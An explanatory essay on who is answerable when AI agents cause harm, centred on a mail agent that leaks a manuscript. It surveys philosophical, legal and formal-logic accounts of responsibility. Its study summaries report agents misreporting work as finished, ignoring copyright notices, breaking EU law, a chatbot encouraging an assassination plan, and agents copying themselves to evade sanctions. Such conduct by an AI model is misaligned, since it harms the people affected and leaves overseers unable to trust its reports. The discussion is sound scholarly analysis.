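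Kiener accepts that an abundance of answerable people is also a problem, because nobody can question everyone who worked on an agent, and it seems arbitrary and unfair to single out a few. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they are, before or after it occurs. He rejected a stronger proposal, by Champagne and Tonkens, that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm their autonomous weapons cause. In the 2024 article, he suggests that volunteers may have been answerable all along, and that their declaration makes it fair for others to pick them out. This helps if a conscientious research leader volunteers, but a company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to.

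### Instructions as a way of doing one's duty

Baum and colleagues adopt strict answerability and add an account of what the leader should do beforehand. Reading each message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and an occasional look at overall patterns is too crude. They propose that the leader do much of the work in advance by writing what they call a *normative agenda*. For the mail agent, its four parts might look like this:

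- **Purposes:** answer routine mail promptly, and give students priority over journalists.
- **Limits:** send no attachments outside the project.
- **Considerations for unclear cases:** collaborators trust the group with unfinished work.
- **Triggers for handing back control:** any request for unpublished material.

The leader then lets the agent work, inspects what it has done over a period and revises the agenda. Inspection can also show leaders what they care about. For example, a leader might not think to write down that students come first until they see a week of declined meetings.

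This proposal draws on a theory of *meaningful human control* that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018. A system is under such control if it meets two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in its design or operation understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to steer the system from moment to moment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing for meaningful human control to address all four gaps they identify.

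A system can track some reasons and miss others. A self-driving car may brake, merge and give way correctly but ignore the passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The mail agent made a similar mistake. It responded to the immediate reasons for sending the manuscript (somebody had asked, and the manuscript was relevant) but not to the group's long-standing commitment to confidentiality. The agenda is supposed to put such broader commitments into a form the agent can follow.

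For this to work, the technology has to meet three requirements. It must let the leader express reasons that allow for exceptions, rather than reducing them to a flat list of rules. It must keep records that a person can read, including patterns across many actions. And it must apply revisions promptly, without fully retraining the model. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably do not meet these requirements in any substantial sense, and that people should put off high-risk uses until agents do.

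They also argue that writing and maintaining the agenda is not merely evidence that the leader has done their duty, but is what doing it consists in:

1. Prospective responsibility is an obligation, attached to a role, to guard against certain harms.
2. The agenda sets out what the leader's role requires, such as protecting confidences and supervising students.
3. For someone who uses an agent, guarding against these harms consists in writing the agenda, inspecting the agent's work and revising the agenda.

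The third step is the most doubtful. The leader might also have a duty to ask collaborators whether an agent may read their work, or to tell them that it already does. We could count these duties as part of maintaining the agenda, but if we count everything a good leader does, the third step becomes true by definition. Baum and colleagues explicitly extend the leader's role to include deciding whether to use an agent at all, with a duty to wait if nobody can properly oversee it.

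### Who answers in four kinds of case

After harm occurs, Baum and colleagues ask whether the agenda and the inspections were good enough for the leader's role. This fits Duff's view that people's earlier duties determine what they later answer for.

If a manuscript leaked even though the leader wrote a reasonable agenda and inspected the agent's work conscientiously, the leader must answer for the leak but is not to blame for it. The leader's answer will consist mostly of the agenda and the inspection records.

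A careless leader must answer for the harm and can also be blamed for it. The leader may have been careless at the start, by writing an agenda that did not mention confidentiality, or later, by never reading what the agent sent.

Even when the leader does everything properly, the system may be unable to turn the agenda into something the agent can use, or the agent may not follow it. The developer must then answer, because these failures are matters of design. The leader is still strictly answerable too, even if the agenda was reasonable. Both owe the collaborator a full answer, and Baum and colleagues regard whom to ask first as a practical matter of governance.

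It may be hard to tell whether the leader was careless or the technology failed. Suppose the agenda said to keep confidential work within the project, and the manuscript arrived without a label but with a note asking the leader to be discreet. The developer could say that the instruction was too vague, and the leader could say that any competent assistant would have understood it.

Baum and colleagues leave the fourth kind of case, which involves several agents or several people in charge, for future work. Suppose the leader's agent properly sends the manuscript to a co-author, whose own agent then forwards it to a stranger. Each agent may have followed its own agenda. Kiener's two conditions would probably make both researchers answerable, since both contributed to the leak and had a duty to protect the manuscript. But there is no shared agenda against which to judge their answers. Baum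 and colleagues also set aside cases in which an institution is in charge, which is a serious limitation because companies and universities deploy many agents.

### Oversight for show

Baum and colleagues use the term "oversight theatre" for cases where an agenda and a series of inspection reports make it look as if somebody is in control when nobody is. It may satisfy a regulator without changing anything the agent does. Signing off a weekly inspection can become as automatic as approving permission requests, and a leader in a hurry might ask another AI system to write the report. In their view, inspecting only for show does not fulfil the leader's duty, and the leader remains answerable. They say their framework makes such theatre easier to recognise but does not prevent it.

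Oversight takes time, and even a sincere leader will probably not keep it up without good tools or support. Leaders may also have to fit their agendas to rules they did not choose, such as an employer's data policy or a funder's confidentiality clause. The people affected need a recognised right to ask questions and the means to use it. A student who does not know that an agent declined the meeting is unlikely to ask for the inspection records.

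### What is missing when nobody is to blame

Some philosophers will say that Matthias's gap remains, because answering for harm is not the same as being to blame for it. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we do not call that a gap. He thinks that if people reliably answered to those they had harmed, it would be unclear why we also needed blame, except where their answers revealed a fault.

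Defenders of the gap can argue that explanations may not provide redress, which *Responsibility Gaps* mentions, or enough incentive to take care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people will have less of this incentive if they can regularly escape blame. That is not a strong objection to Kiener, since careless people are still blameworthy on his view, but it is stronger if carelessness is hard to prove.

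The best case for a remaining gap uses a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which *Responsibility Gaps* discusses. A gap exists if nobody is responsible for something a very limited agent does, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Floods do not pass the test because no agent is involved. Most of us would blame a human secretary who forwarded the manuscript without bothering to check whether it was confidential. If an AI agent does the same thing and the leader and developer were both careful, the collaborator has people to question but nobody to blame. This gap is fairly narrow, because it disappears if a careful secretary could have made the same mistake.

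Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. The handbook chapter argues that we can sometimes achieve the purposes of blame without blaming anyone. A programmer may be able to stop an AI system from repeating a mistake without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier without naming a culprit. Oimann and Tollon trace part of the dispute to an older disagreement. Some philosophers think facts about people's abilities, such as their control over events, determine whether we may hold them responsible. Others think our practices of holding people responsible are more fundamental. Oimann and Tollon found no one in the second group who believed in a responsibility gap.

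Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI systems with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because we do not yet know whether we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges. Without such standards, the collaborator has little basis for judging the leader's claim to have been careful.

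## Whether an AI agent can itself hold duties or answer for its acts

A mail agent can take in an instruction about confidentiality and act differently because of it. That might be enough for it to hold a duty before an event, even if it could not properly answer for the event afterwards. A bridge cannot respond to instructions in this way, and nobody thinks it has a duty to stay up. If AI agents are like bridges, only people can have duties concerning them or answer for the harm they do.

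### Holding a duty and carrying out a task

A thermostat keeps a room warm but has no duty to do so. To hold a duty, an agent would have to recognise reasons for and against an action, anticipate its consequences, and let both affect what it does.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents can do enough of this to hold legal duties. After a stabbing, we blame the person and not the knife. But if a knife could detect that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They focus mainly on future agents as capable as human experts, but believe that existing systems already meet the basic requirements.

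Tests of moral perception have had mixed results. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six language models (the kind of AI model inside most agents) short moral scenarios and had members of the public compare their answers with human ones. On scenarios from published research, no model did worse than laypeople. The researchers then wrote new scenarios without morally loaded words and mixed the important facts with irrelevant details. On these, three models did significantly worse than laypeople at picking out what mattered. The comparison was fairly demanding, since the researchers had chosen the best of several human answers to each scenario, but professional philosophers did no better than the laypeople.

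Irrelevant material can also change what a model chooses. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) placed short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. In one small model, unpleasant stories cut the probability of the moral choice by over 30% on average, even in easy cases like whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, often showed no significant effect. Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who seem to be less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, so some instability in a model's choices does not by itself rule out its holding duties.

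Newer models do better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them by having each list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting stories, details or old chats. The distractions often changed the length of the lists but had little effect on their content. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 means the same content. Answers to unrelated cases scored about 0.61. Stable answers can still be wrong, and analysing a written case is easier than noticing a moral problem in the middle of a job.

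### Staying within legal limits

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) tested the conduct of 11 agents by having them choose images for websites, merchandise and pitch decks from a collection in which half the images were free to use and half were under copyright. The images looked alike, but an agent could check a file's copyright notice. The researchers also gave the tasks to 176 people without legal training.

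| What the user said | Agents that chose a copyrighted image | People who did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about copyright | 38–50% | 33–40% |
| Respect copyright | 10–25% | 0–7% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 20–38% (closed models); 52–67% (models anyone can download) | 46–50% |

Without a reminder, some agents did no better than chance, which would mean picking a copyrighted image about half the time. People did little better, but they complied almost perfectly once told to. The closed models infringed copyright less often when the user dismissed licences than when the user did not mention them. Hui and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning licences may have prompted more care.

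They also examined 100 of the violations. In about 45%, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In another 25%, it opened the notice but chose the image anyway, sometimes assuming that the user must have cleared the rights because the file was in the project folder. The mail agent could make the same mistake about a manuscript by assuming that anything in the inbox is fit to send.

In *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues gave seven models ordinary office requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The best model stayed within the law in about 55% of runs and the worst in 38%. Adding the relevant legal text to the best model's instructions made almost no difference. Some results rest on few usable runs because the models often did not use the necessary tool.

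The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better. But ignorance of the law was probably not the main problem even then. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's o3 model had earned several A+ grades in law school exams. The copyright agents could follow a rule when reminded of it, but often did not look for one. Goodin's idea of seeing to it that something is so includes checking without a prompt, and the agents fell well short of that. Neither study covers limits that come with a role, such as a secretary's duty to keep a colleague's draft private, or measures how well agents foresee the results of many small decisions, like the declined meetings that led to a student losing their supervision.

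### Functional moral agency

Even perfect scores would not settle whether an agent has moral duties. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can produce good moral judgments without the understanding or concern a person would bring to them. Defenders of *functional moral agency* reply that we should look at how a system behaves and how its assessments affect that behaviour, rather than what it feels.

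It is difficult to define moral agency by function without counting too many things as moral agents. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, tests functional accounts with the example of a mosquito that gives a sleeping child malaria. The mosquito causes grave harm but does nothing immoral, so a sound account should not count it as a moral agent.

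The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders counted anything as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts independently, adapts and can do good or harm, which includes a mosquito. The philosopher Thomas Powers also required internal states that serve as the agent's own reasons for acting, but Porter thinks a mosquito has those too. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen required a system to monitor and assess how its actions affect those it could harm. Porter considers their account more promising because a mosquito fails this test.

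Porter adds the stricter condition that the system sometimes sets aside its own goal to help somebody else reach theirs, and that it learns to do this while in use rather than through explicit training. Porter concludes that no system in 2021 was a moral agent, but that a future one might share a small part of the responsibility with the people who delegated to it.

Agents built on language models come closer to Wallach and Allen's condition than most earlier systems, since they can list the people whom an email might hurt. It is harder to say whether they meet Porter's condition. If the mail agent holds back a manuscript and so fails to finish its task, it may just be doing what its developer trained it to do. But that training doesn't obviously count against it, since parents also train their children to be considerate.

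### What it takes to answer for something

Suppose the collaborator asks the agent why it sent the manuscript. The agent would need several things we assume the research leader has for its reply to count as answering for the act and for the collaborator to have any recourse.

| Condition | The leader | The mail agent | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving true reasons | Can explain, honestly or not | Can generate an explanation | Disputed |
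| Persisting as the same agent | Has one body and one legal name | Others can copy, update or erase it | Not by default |
| Being moved by blame | Can feel guilt and fear for a reputation | Can change its behaviour after correction | Disputed |
| Having something to lose or pay with | Has a job and savings | Owns nothing | No |

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's article compares this record to a person's written account of what they were doing and why, and suggests that courts could use the record as evidence of the agent's intentions. Courts would need to check it, though. In some of the copyright violations, Hui and colleagues found that the model's reasoning or inspection steps referred to a file that did not exist, and agents sometimes report work as finished when it is not. People also give false reasons, but we can usually question a person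 again later and compare the two accounts.

When an AI agent is asked to answer for an act, it may be unclear whether it is still the same agent that acted. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a history of interactions plus data, tools and connecting code, all running on an underlying model. The developer may replace the model overnight while the history stays the same. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, note that some people with chatbot companions experience such a replacement as a death, even though their conversations survive.

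The more practical worry is that an agent could evade sanctions by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company may close it and open an identical one. Leibo and colleagues outline two remedies. One is to give each agent a permanent identifier backed by a deposit, which the agent forfeits for misconduct. The other is to let an agent operate only if a supervisor and an organisation vouch for it, and to penalise them as well if they fail to monitor it.

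As for blame, the workshop report notes that agents by default lack the fear of prison, concern for reputation and dislike of lawsuits that help keep human officials within the law. Leibo and colleagues emphasise that sanctions can also reform, because developers can turn criticism into training signals that make an error less likely. But a developer can improve a spam filter in the same way, without the filter understanding the criticism. There is little reason to think that agents can respond to blame if that requires guilt. They sometimes can if it only requires changing course because somebody has pointed out a good reason to, though an agent without lasting memory may need the same correction repeatedly.

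Compensation is easier to arrange. Roman slave owners could give a slave a fund for doing business, the *peculium*, and the owner was liable only up to its value. Leibo and colleagues propose a digital version, in which agents must have registered capital or insurance. The collaborator could then receive compensation, but the money would come from whoever had paid into the fund. This arrangement would deter the agent itself only if the prospect of losing money affected the agent's choices.

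### Tools, companies and ships

Courts treat AI systems as tools. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an AI system is property under current law, with no rights, duties or direct liability. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a case that tests this approach. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. It replied that it was impressed and that the plan was wise. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he acted. Krook thinks that a human who had said these things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot could not be guilty because it had no legal personhood and, in law, no mind capable of guilt.

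Courts regularly fine companies, even though companies have no minds, at least in the ordinary sense. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with group agents such as companies and states. Both are non-human and pursue goals, and List tentatively argues that both could be responsible under certain conditions, including the ability to make moral judgments and act on them. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take on the liability.

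The comparison with companies shows that legal responsibility does not require a body or feelings. It is less helpful on whether an agent could answer for its acts without people behind it, because a company's staff think and act for it, and they can be ashamed of what it did or lose their jobs over it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a company's legal responsibility always leads back to identifiable humans. It also reports that no AI system has yet received legal personhood, but cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that existing company statutes may already allow an algorithm to direct a company. Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, warns that regulators might not be able to control such companies effectively.

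Leibo and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system is *really* a person. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives something to solve a problem, and argue that we can divide the bundle. Maritime courts let people sue a ship, and may have it seized and sold, because its owner may be far away or hidden. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise the Māori view of it as an ancestor to whom people owe care. Similarly, an AI agent might be open to sanctions and able to make contracts without having a vote, and without anyone supposing that it is conscious.

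Leibo and colleagues' strongest example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They argue that requiring every agent to have a responsible owner would not be enough, because owners can also hide behind shell companies. These concerns have little bearing on the mail agent, whose owner is nearby and easy to find. Even if an agent has no owner, a court might order its servers shut down and its money seized, as it might with abandoned property. Leibo and colleagues could accept that, since they judge a status by whether it is useful, but then the status would need to do something that property law cannot.

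### Legal duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a narrower status, that of *legal actor*. A legal actor is something the law recognises as acting on its own account and having duties, whether or not it has rights. The law already protects young children and some rivers while imposing few or no duties on them, and O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical obstacle to giving something duties but few or no rights. The only historical precedent they find is slavery, which they reject as a model.

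Many legal duties depend on what somebody knew or intended. The article suggests that courts could infer this from outward evidence, as they do with people, and might treat an agent as knowing any information it received as input. By that rule, the mail agent would count as knowing that the manuscript was confidential if the collaborator's covering note was among the messages it processed.

A simpler option is to say that an agent "broke the law" whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) calls this the fictive approach and grants that it is easier to introduce because it needs no new legal category. But he expects it to fail as agents become less like people. A jury would struggle to imagine a human who copies themselves, erases their memory and talks to hundreds of people at once. The approach also cannot handle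 laws written only for AI agents, because no human could break them.

Giving an agent a duty does not ensure that it will comply. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that developers do not write a trained model's behaviour rule by rule, so they cannot simply design out unlawful conduct. The copyright and EU results support this objection. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's article would require developers and deployers to make sure that their agents follow the law, so in practice much of the work would fall to them. The agent's own duty would then serve mainly as the standard for judging whether they had succeeded, which is useful but falls far short of making the agent answer for its own acts.

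### Whether a responsible agent would shield its makers

The main objection to all these proposals is that they would let companies shift blame to the agent. A developer could say that the agent had its own duties and broke them. The public already partly blames AI systems, and some legislators have moved to rule out the defence that a system "acted autonomously".

The usual reply is that one party's responsibility need not reduce another's. Zimmerman made the same point about the crash that Carol and Dan both contributed to. If a human secretary carelessly leaks a manuscript, that does not make an employer who never mentioned confidentiality any less careless. Porter likewise holds that a delegate can share responsibility with the person who delegated. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reverse the objection, arguing that if agents had no duties, people could escape the duties that come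 with a human employee by using software instead.

This is convincing for blame and answerability. The collaborator can demand a full explanation from the leader and the developer whatever the agent says. It is less convincing for compensation, because a loss is a fixed sum that somebody has to pay. A fund on the Roman model would be designed to protect the owner. If the agent's fund held €5,000 and the leak cost the collaborator €50,000, the collaborator would be €45,000 short unless the leader, the university or the developer remained liable for the rest.

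Lawmakers could also make one party's responsibility depend on another's. One proposal in the workshop report would hold developers to a lower standard of care the more reasonably their agent had behaved. The report also suggests that it may be unjust to hold people fully responsible if their agent used criminal means to carry out an innocent request. Reducing responsibility seems fair for a leader who could not have expected the agent to use such means, but much less so for a developer who had seen it do so in testing.

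## Formal models that compute responsibility before and after an action

Much of the argument about the leaked manuscript depends on who could have prevented the leak. Computer scientists have defined "could have prevented" precisely enough for a program to check it, either in a plan before the agent acts or in a record of what the agent did. Most of their models cover only causal responsibility, meaning whether someone's choices made a difference to an outcome.

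### Plans, histories and outcomes

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) describes two self-driving cars at a junction. At each step, each car can move or wait. If only one moves, it crosses, but if both move, they collide and neither can move again. A *plan* lists one car's action at each step. The two plans and the starting position produce a *history*, a step-by-step record of the actions and their results.

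An *outcome* is a statement that is true or false of a whole history, such as "there is eventually a collision". Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. It adds terms about time, such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. A developer could use it to give the mail agent the rule "no file goes to an outsider until the leader has approved it".

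Parker and colleagues define three kinds of causal responsibility, including active and passive responsibility. An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if its actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable from the start. It is *passively* responsible if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it while everyone else acted as they did. If two cars collide, both are passively responsible, because either could have waited. Neither is actively responsible, because the other car could still have prevented the crash. A car that waits forever is actively responsible for failing to cross, because its waiting guarantees that outcome whatever the other car does.

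Neither definition works if three people push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough. No one person's push guaranteed the fall, and no one person could have prevented it by stopping. But each is *contributively* responsible, meaning that they belong to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome and would not have guaranteed it without their part. Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. This rules out only a causal responsibility gap, since the contributors may all have good excuses, or the only contributor may be an AI agent.

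### Anticipating responsibility

*Attribution* applies these definitions to a history that has already happened, while *anticipation* applies them to one agent's plan before that agent knows what the others will do. An agent anticipates responsibility if it would be responsible in at least one case it considers possible. For example, a car that plans to move immediately anticipates passive responsibility for a collision, because the other car may move too.

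Parker and colleagues say that their model covers only backward-looking responsibility, so an agent that anticipates responsibility is predicting what others could later attribute to it. This differs from prospective responsibility in the philosophers' sense of a duty, but it is close to Feinberg's view that calling people responsible in advance often means that they will be open to judgment later. Someone still has to program the car to treat collisions as bad.

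Anticipating responsibility can help agents coordinate without communicating. If every agent chooses a plan that could never make it passively responsible for a bad outcome, that outcome will not occur unless it was inevitable. The cars at the junction can do this by staying where they are, but then nobody crosses. A mail agent could avoid all responsibility for leaks by never sending anything. A useful agent would have to weigh leaks against unanswered mail, but Parker and colleagues leave comparisons across several outcomes for future work.

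*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed plans with strategies that react to events. LTLf is a temporal logic for histories that end. In one example, an agent looks after a plant that needs watering exactly once, and rain counts as watering. The agent fails if it never waters the plant and the weather stays dry, or if it waters the plant in the morning and rain also falls, so with either strategy a different choice may turn out to have been better.

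An agent bears *weak* passive responsibility if, given the actual weather, another strategy would have avoided the bad outcome. It bears *strong* passive responsibility if that other strategy would also have done at least as well in all other possible weather. For example, an agent that waters the plant day and night bears strong passive responsibility if it rains once, because never watering would have succeeded then and could not have done worse in other weather, since watering day and night is always too much.

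An agent often cannot avoid the risk of weak passive responsibility, but it can always avoid the strong kind because at least one *best-effort* strategy always exists. A strategy is best-effort if no alternative does at least as well in every situation and better in some. The difference between weak and strong responsibility resembles philosophers' distinction between having something to explain and having no excuse.

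Suppose the mail agent must neither leak confidential files nor hold up legitimate requests. If nothing shows whether a file is confidential, either sending it or holding it could turn out to be wrong, and neither choice makes the agent strongly responsible. But if the collaborator's cover note asked for discretion, a strategy of reading such notes first would do at least as well in every case, assuming that reading takes no time and the notes are accurate. An agent that sent the manuscript without reading the note would then be strongly responsible for the leak. Many of the agents Hui and colleagues tested made the same mistake when they chose images without opening the copyright notice.

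### How hard the checks are

In the model of Parker and colleagues, checking for passive responsibility is NP-complete, both before and after the event. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed alternative plan would have prevented the harm, but no known method finds such a plan quickly in every case. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, one agent has 10²⁰ plans to choose from. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and basic planning problems are NP-complete too, so the result does not make such checks useless. However, an agent cannot count on finishing one before it has to act.

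In De Giacomo and colleagues' model, the time needed to check responsibility grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the agent's strategy and, in attribution, with the length of the history. For strong passive responsibility, it can grow doubly exponentially with the complexity of the rule or the environment, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. Checks for active and weak passive responsibility are less hard than this for complicated rules, but equally hard for complicated environments. Attribution is in the same difficulty classes as anticipation, so knowing what happened does not make the worst cases easier.

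A mail agent might therefore be able to check one short rule against a simple model of its inbox, but not a whole agenda against everything people might write. The method also requires the agent's strategy to be expressed as a finite machine with a fixed response to each input in each state, and agents built on language models do not come in that form. Before selling the agent, a developer could more realistically check the simpler software around the model, such as a filter on outgoing mail.

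### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

All these definitions give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a factor came to making the difference on its own. If a factor helped cause an outcome, its *degree of responsibility* is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this factor alone would have made the difference. A factor that was not a cause scores 0.

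Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Any one voter would have been decisive only if five others had voted the other way, making the result 6 to 5. So k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the result was instead 6 to 5, each of the winner's six supporters was already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1.

The six supporters' scores add up to 6, so the scores are not shares of a total. *AUDITA* (2026), which computes such scores from records of AI incidents, makes the same point. A lone voter who elects somebody by 1 to 0 also scores 1, and so does each of the winner's supporters in a vote of 100 to 99, although those supporters could say that many others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

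### The leaked manuscript, calculated both ways

Suppose the developer built no filter for outgoing attachments, the leader wrote no rule about confidential files, and the manuscript leaked.

In the first version of the case, either safeguard would have stopped the leak. Adding the filter would have been enough without any other change, so k is 0 and the developer's omission scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The leader's omission also scores 1 for the same reason.

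In the second version, both safeguards were needed, perhaps because the filter blocks only files that the leader's rule identifies as confidential. The filter would have made a difference only if the leader had also written the rule. So k is 1, and the developer's omission and the leader's each score 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

The other definitions classify the two versions differently. The last row of the table uses the definition from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), under which people are responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did.

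| Measure | Either safeguard was enough | Both safeguards were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Active responsibility | Neither | Both |
| Passive responsibility | Both | Neither |
| Contributive responsibility | Both | Both |
| Could have guaranteed prevention | Both | Neither |

In the second version, each safeguard would have been useless without the other, which halves both parties' scores. That is a poor excuse if both had a duty to do their part, and each omission was enough to guarantee the leak. The scores are also a poor guide to who should pay. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because of another's.

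The second version has a responsibility gap by Jiang and Naumov's definition. In their example, a prisoner can be spared execution only if both a clemency board and the state governor agree. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, but the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life alone. Similarly, the developer finishes the agent before the leader writes any rules, and neither could have guaranteed secrecy alone. The same case has no gap under contributive responsibility, so part of the dispute over responsibility gaps is about definitions.

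Other models calculate shares of responsibility that add up to the total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the *Shapley value*, which is the average amount each party adds to the probability of harm across every order in which the parties could be added. The developer and the leader each get half the responsibility in both versions of the leak.

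Their example has two cars that approach a snowy junction and do not brake. If they had braked, the first would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. The probability of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 to divide between them. The first car's share is the average amount by which its braking would have lowered the probability of a crash, with the second car braking (0.6 − 0.12) and without (1 − 0.2), or 0.64. The second car's share, calculated the same way, is 0.24. The first car gets more because its braking would have helped more. That seems unfair if the second car would have slid only because its owner never replaced the worn tyres, since the owner's neglect then reduces that car's share.

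### Using the scores in advance

A developer can also calculate the degree of responsibility while everything is working. If both safeguards are in place and either is enough to keep the manuscript secret, each scores 1/2, and the system can survive the failure of one. If both are needed, each scores 1, and the manuscript leaks as soon as one fails. Chockler and Halpern therefore recommend that no component of a fault-tolerant system have a high score. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) suggests using these degrees to measure the resilience of systems in which people and AI agents work together.

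Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, connect forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility with a theorem about games whose players remember what they have seen. A group is forward responsible for an outcome if, in every course of play that leads to the outcome, some of its members could at some point have prevented it, and no smaller group within it meets this condition. If either safeguard is enough, the developer and the leader are each forward responsible alone. If both are needed, they are forward responsible only together. A university can use the theorem to identify who is able to take on the duty, but not to decide which of two able parties should have it.

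### Duty, knowledge and the choice of variables

A colleague who could have prevented the leak by switching off the office network would also score 1 for not doing so. Nobody would ask that colleague to answer for the leak, because keeping the leader's mail confidential was never their job. The formula cannot distinguish the colleague from the leader unless somebody first specifies whose duty it was to protect the mail, which supports Duff's view that people's earlier duties determine what they must answer for.

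The models also need information about what people could have known. In Parker and colleagues' model, agents know how their world works and consider every plan by the others possible, so any harm that occurs counts as foreseeable. The researchers say it would be more intuitive to require that the harm was reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities.

Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the *degree of blame*, does use probabilities. It is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. For example, in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

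Suppose a leader skipped the rule because they thought it 80% likely that the developer had installed a filter that would be enough by itself. If a request for the manuscript was certain to come, the leader's degree of blame is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. But if the manual plainly stated that there was no filter, and a careful leader would have read it, we should use the beliefs the leader ought to have had, and the degree of blame becomes 1. Chockler and Halpern allow either calculation, but the formula does not determine how much a leader ought to read.

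Measures of responsibility that ignore what agents know can produce strange results. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, describe two self-driving cars heading towards a pedestrian. A building blocks one car's view of her, and that car hits her first. On their reading of the basic measure, each car's action scores 1/2, regardless of what either car could see. Models that include knowledge can excuse the car with the blocked view, though perhaps not if it could have got information about the road ahead from the other car.

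The results also depend on which variables the investigator chooses. As Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a model of lung cancer that leaves out smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause. Suppose both safeguards were needed, but the investigator divides the missing filter into two parts, one to detect confidential files and one to block them. Two other changes are then needed before the leader's rule makes the difference, so the leader's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although the leader did nothing differently. If the investigator also includes the agent's decision to send the manuscript, that decision gets the highest score, 1, even though the agent is the party least able to answer for it.

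Halpern considers it an advantage that people must argue over which model best describes the facts, as lawyers already do. But if only the developer knows how the agent works, the collaborator will have a harder time making their case.

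## What tort law asks of developers and deployers

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever wrongfully caused the harm, usually for money. Before an accident, it requires people in general terms to be careful. Afterwards, a court decides whether a particular person was careful enough and, if not, what they owe. The most common claim, negligence, fits Duff's thesis well, because defendants pay only if they failed in a duty they already had.

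### Negligence by the developer and by the deployer

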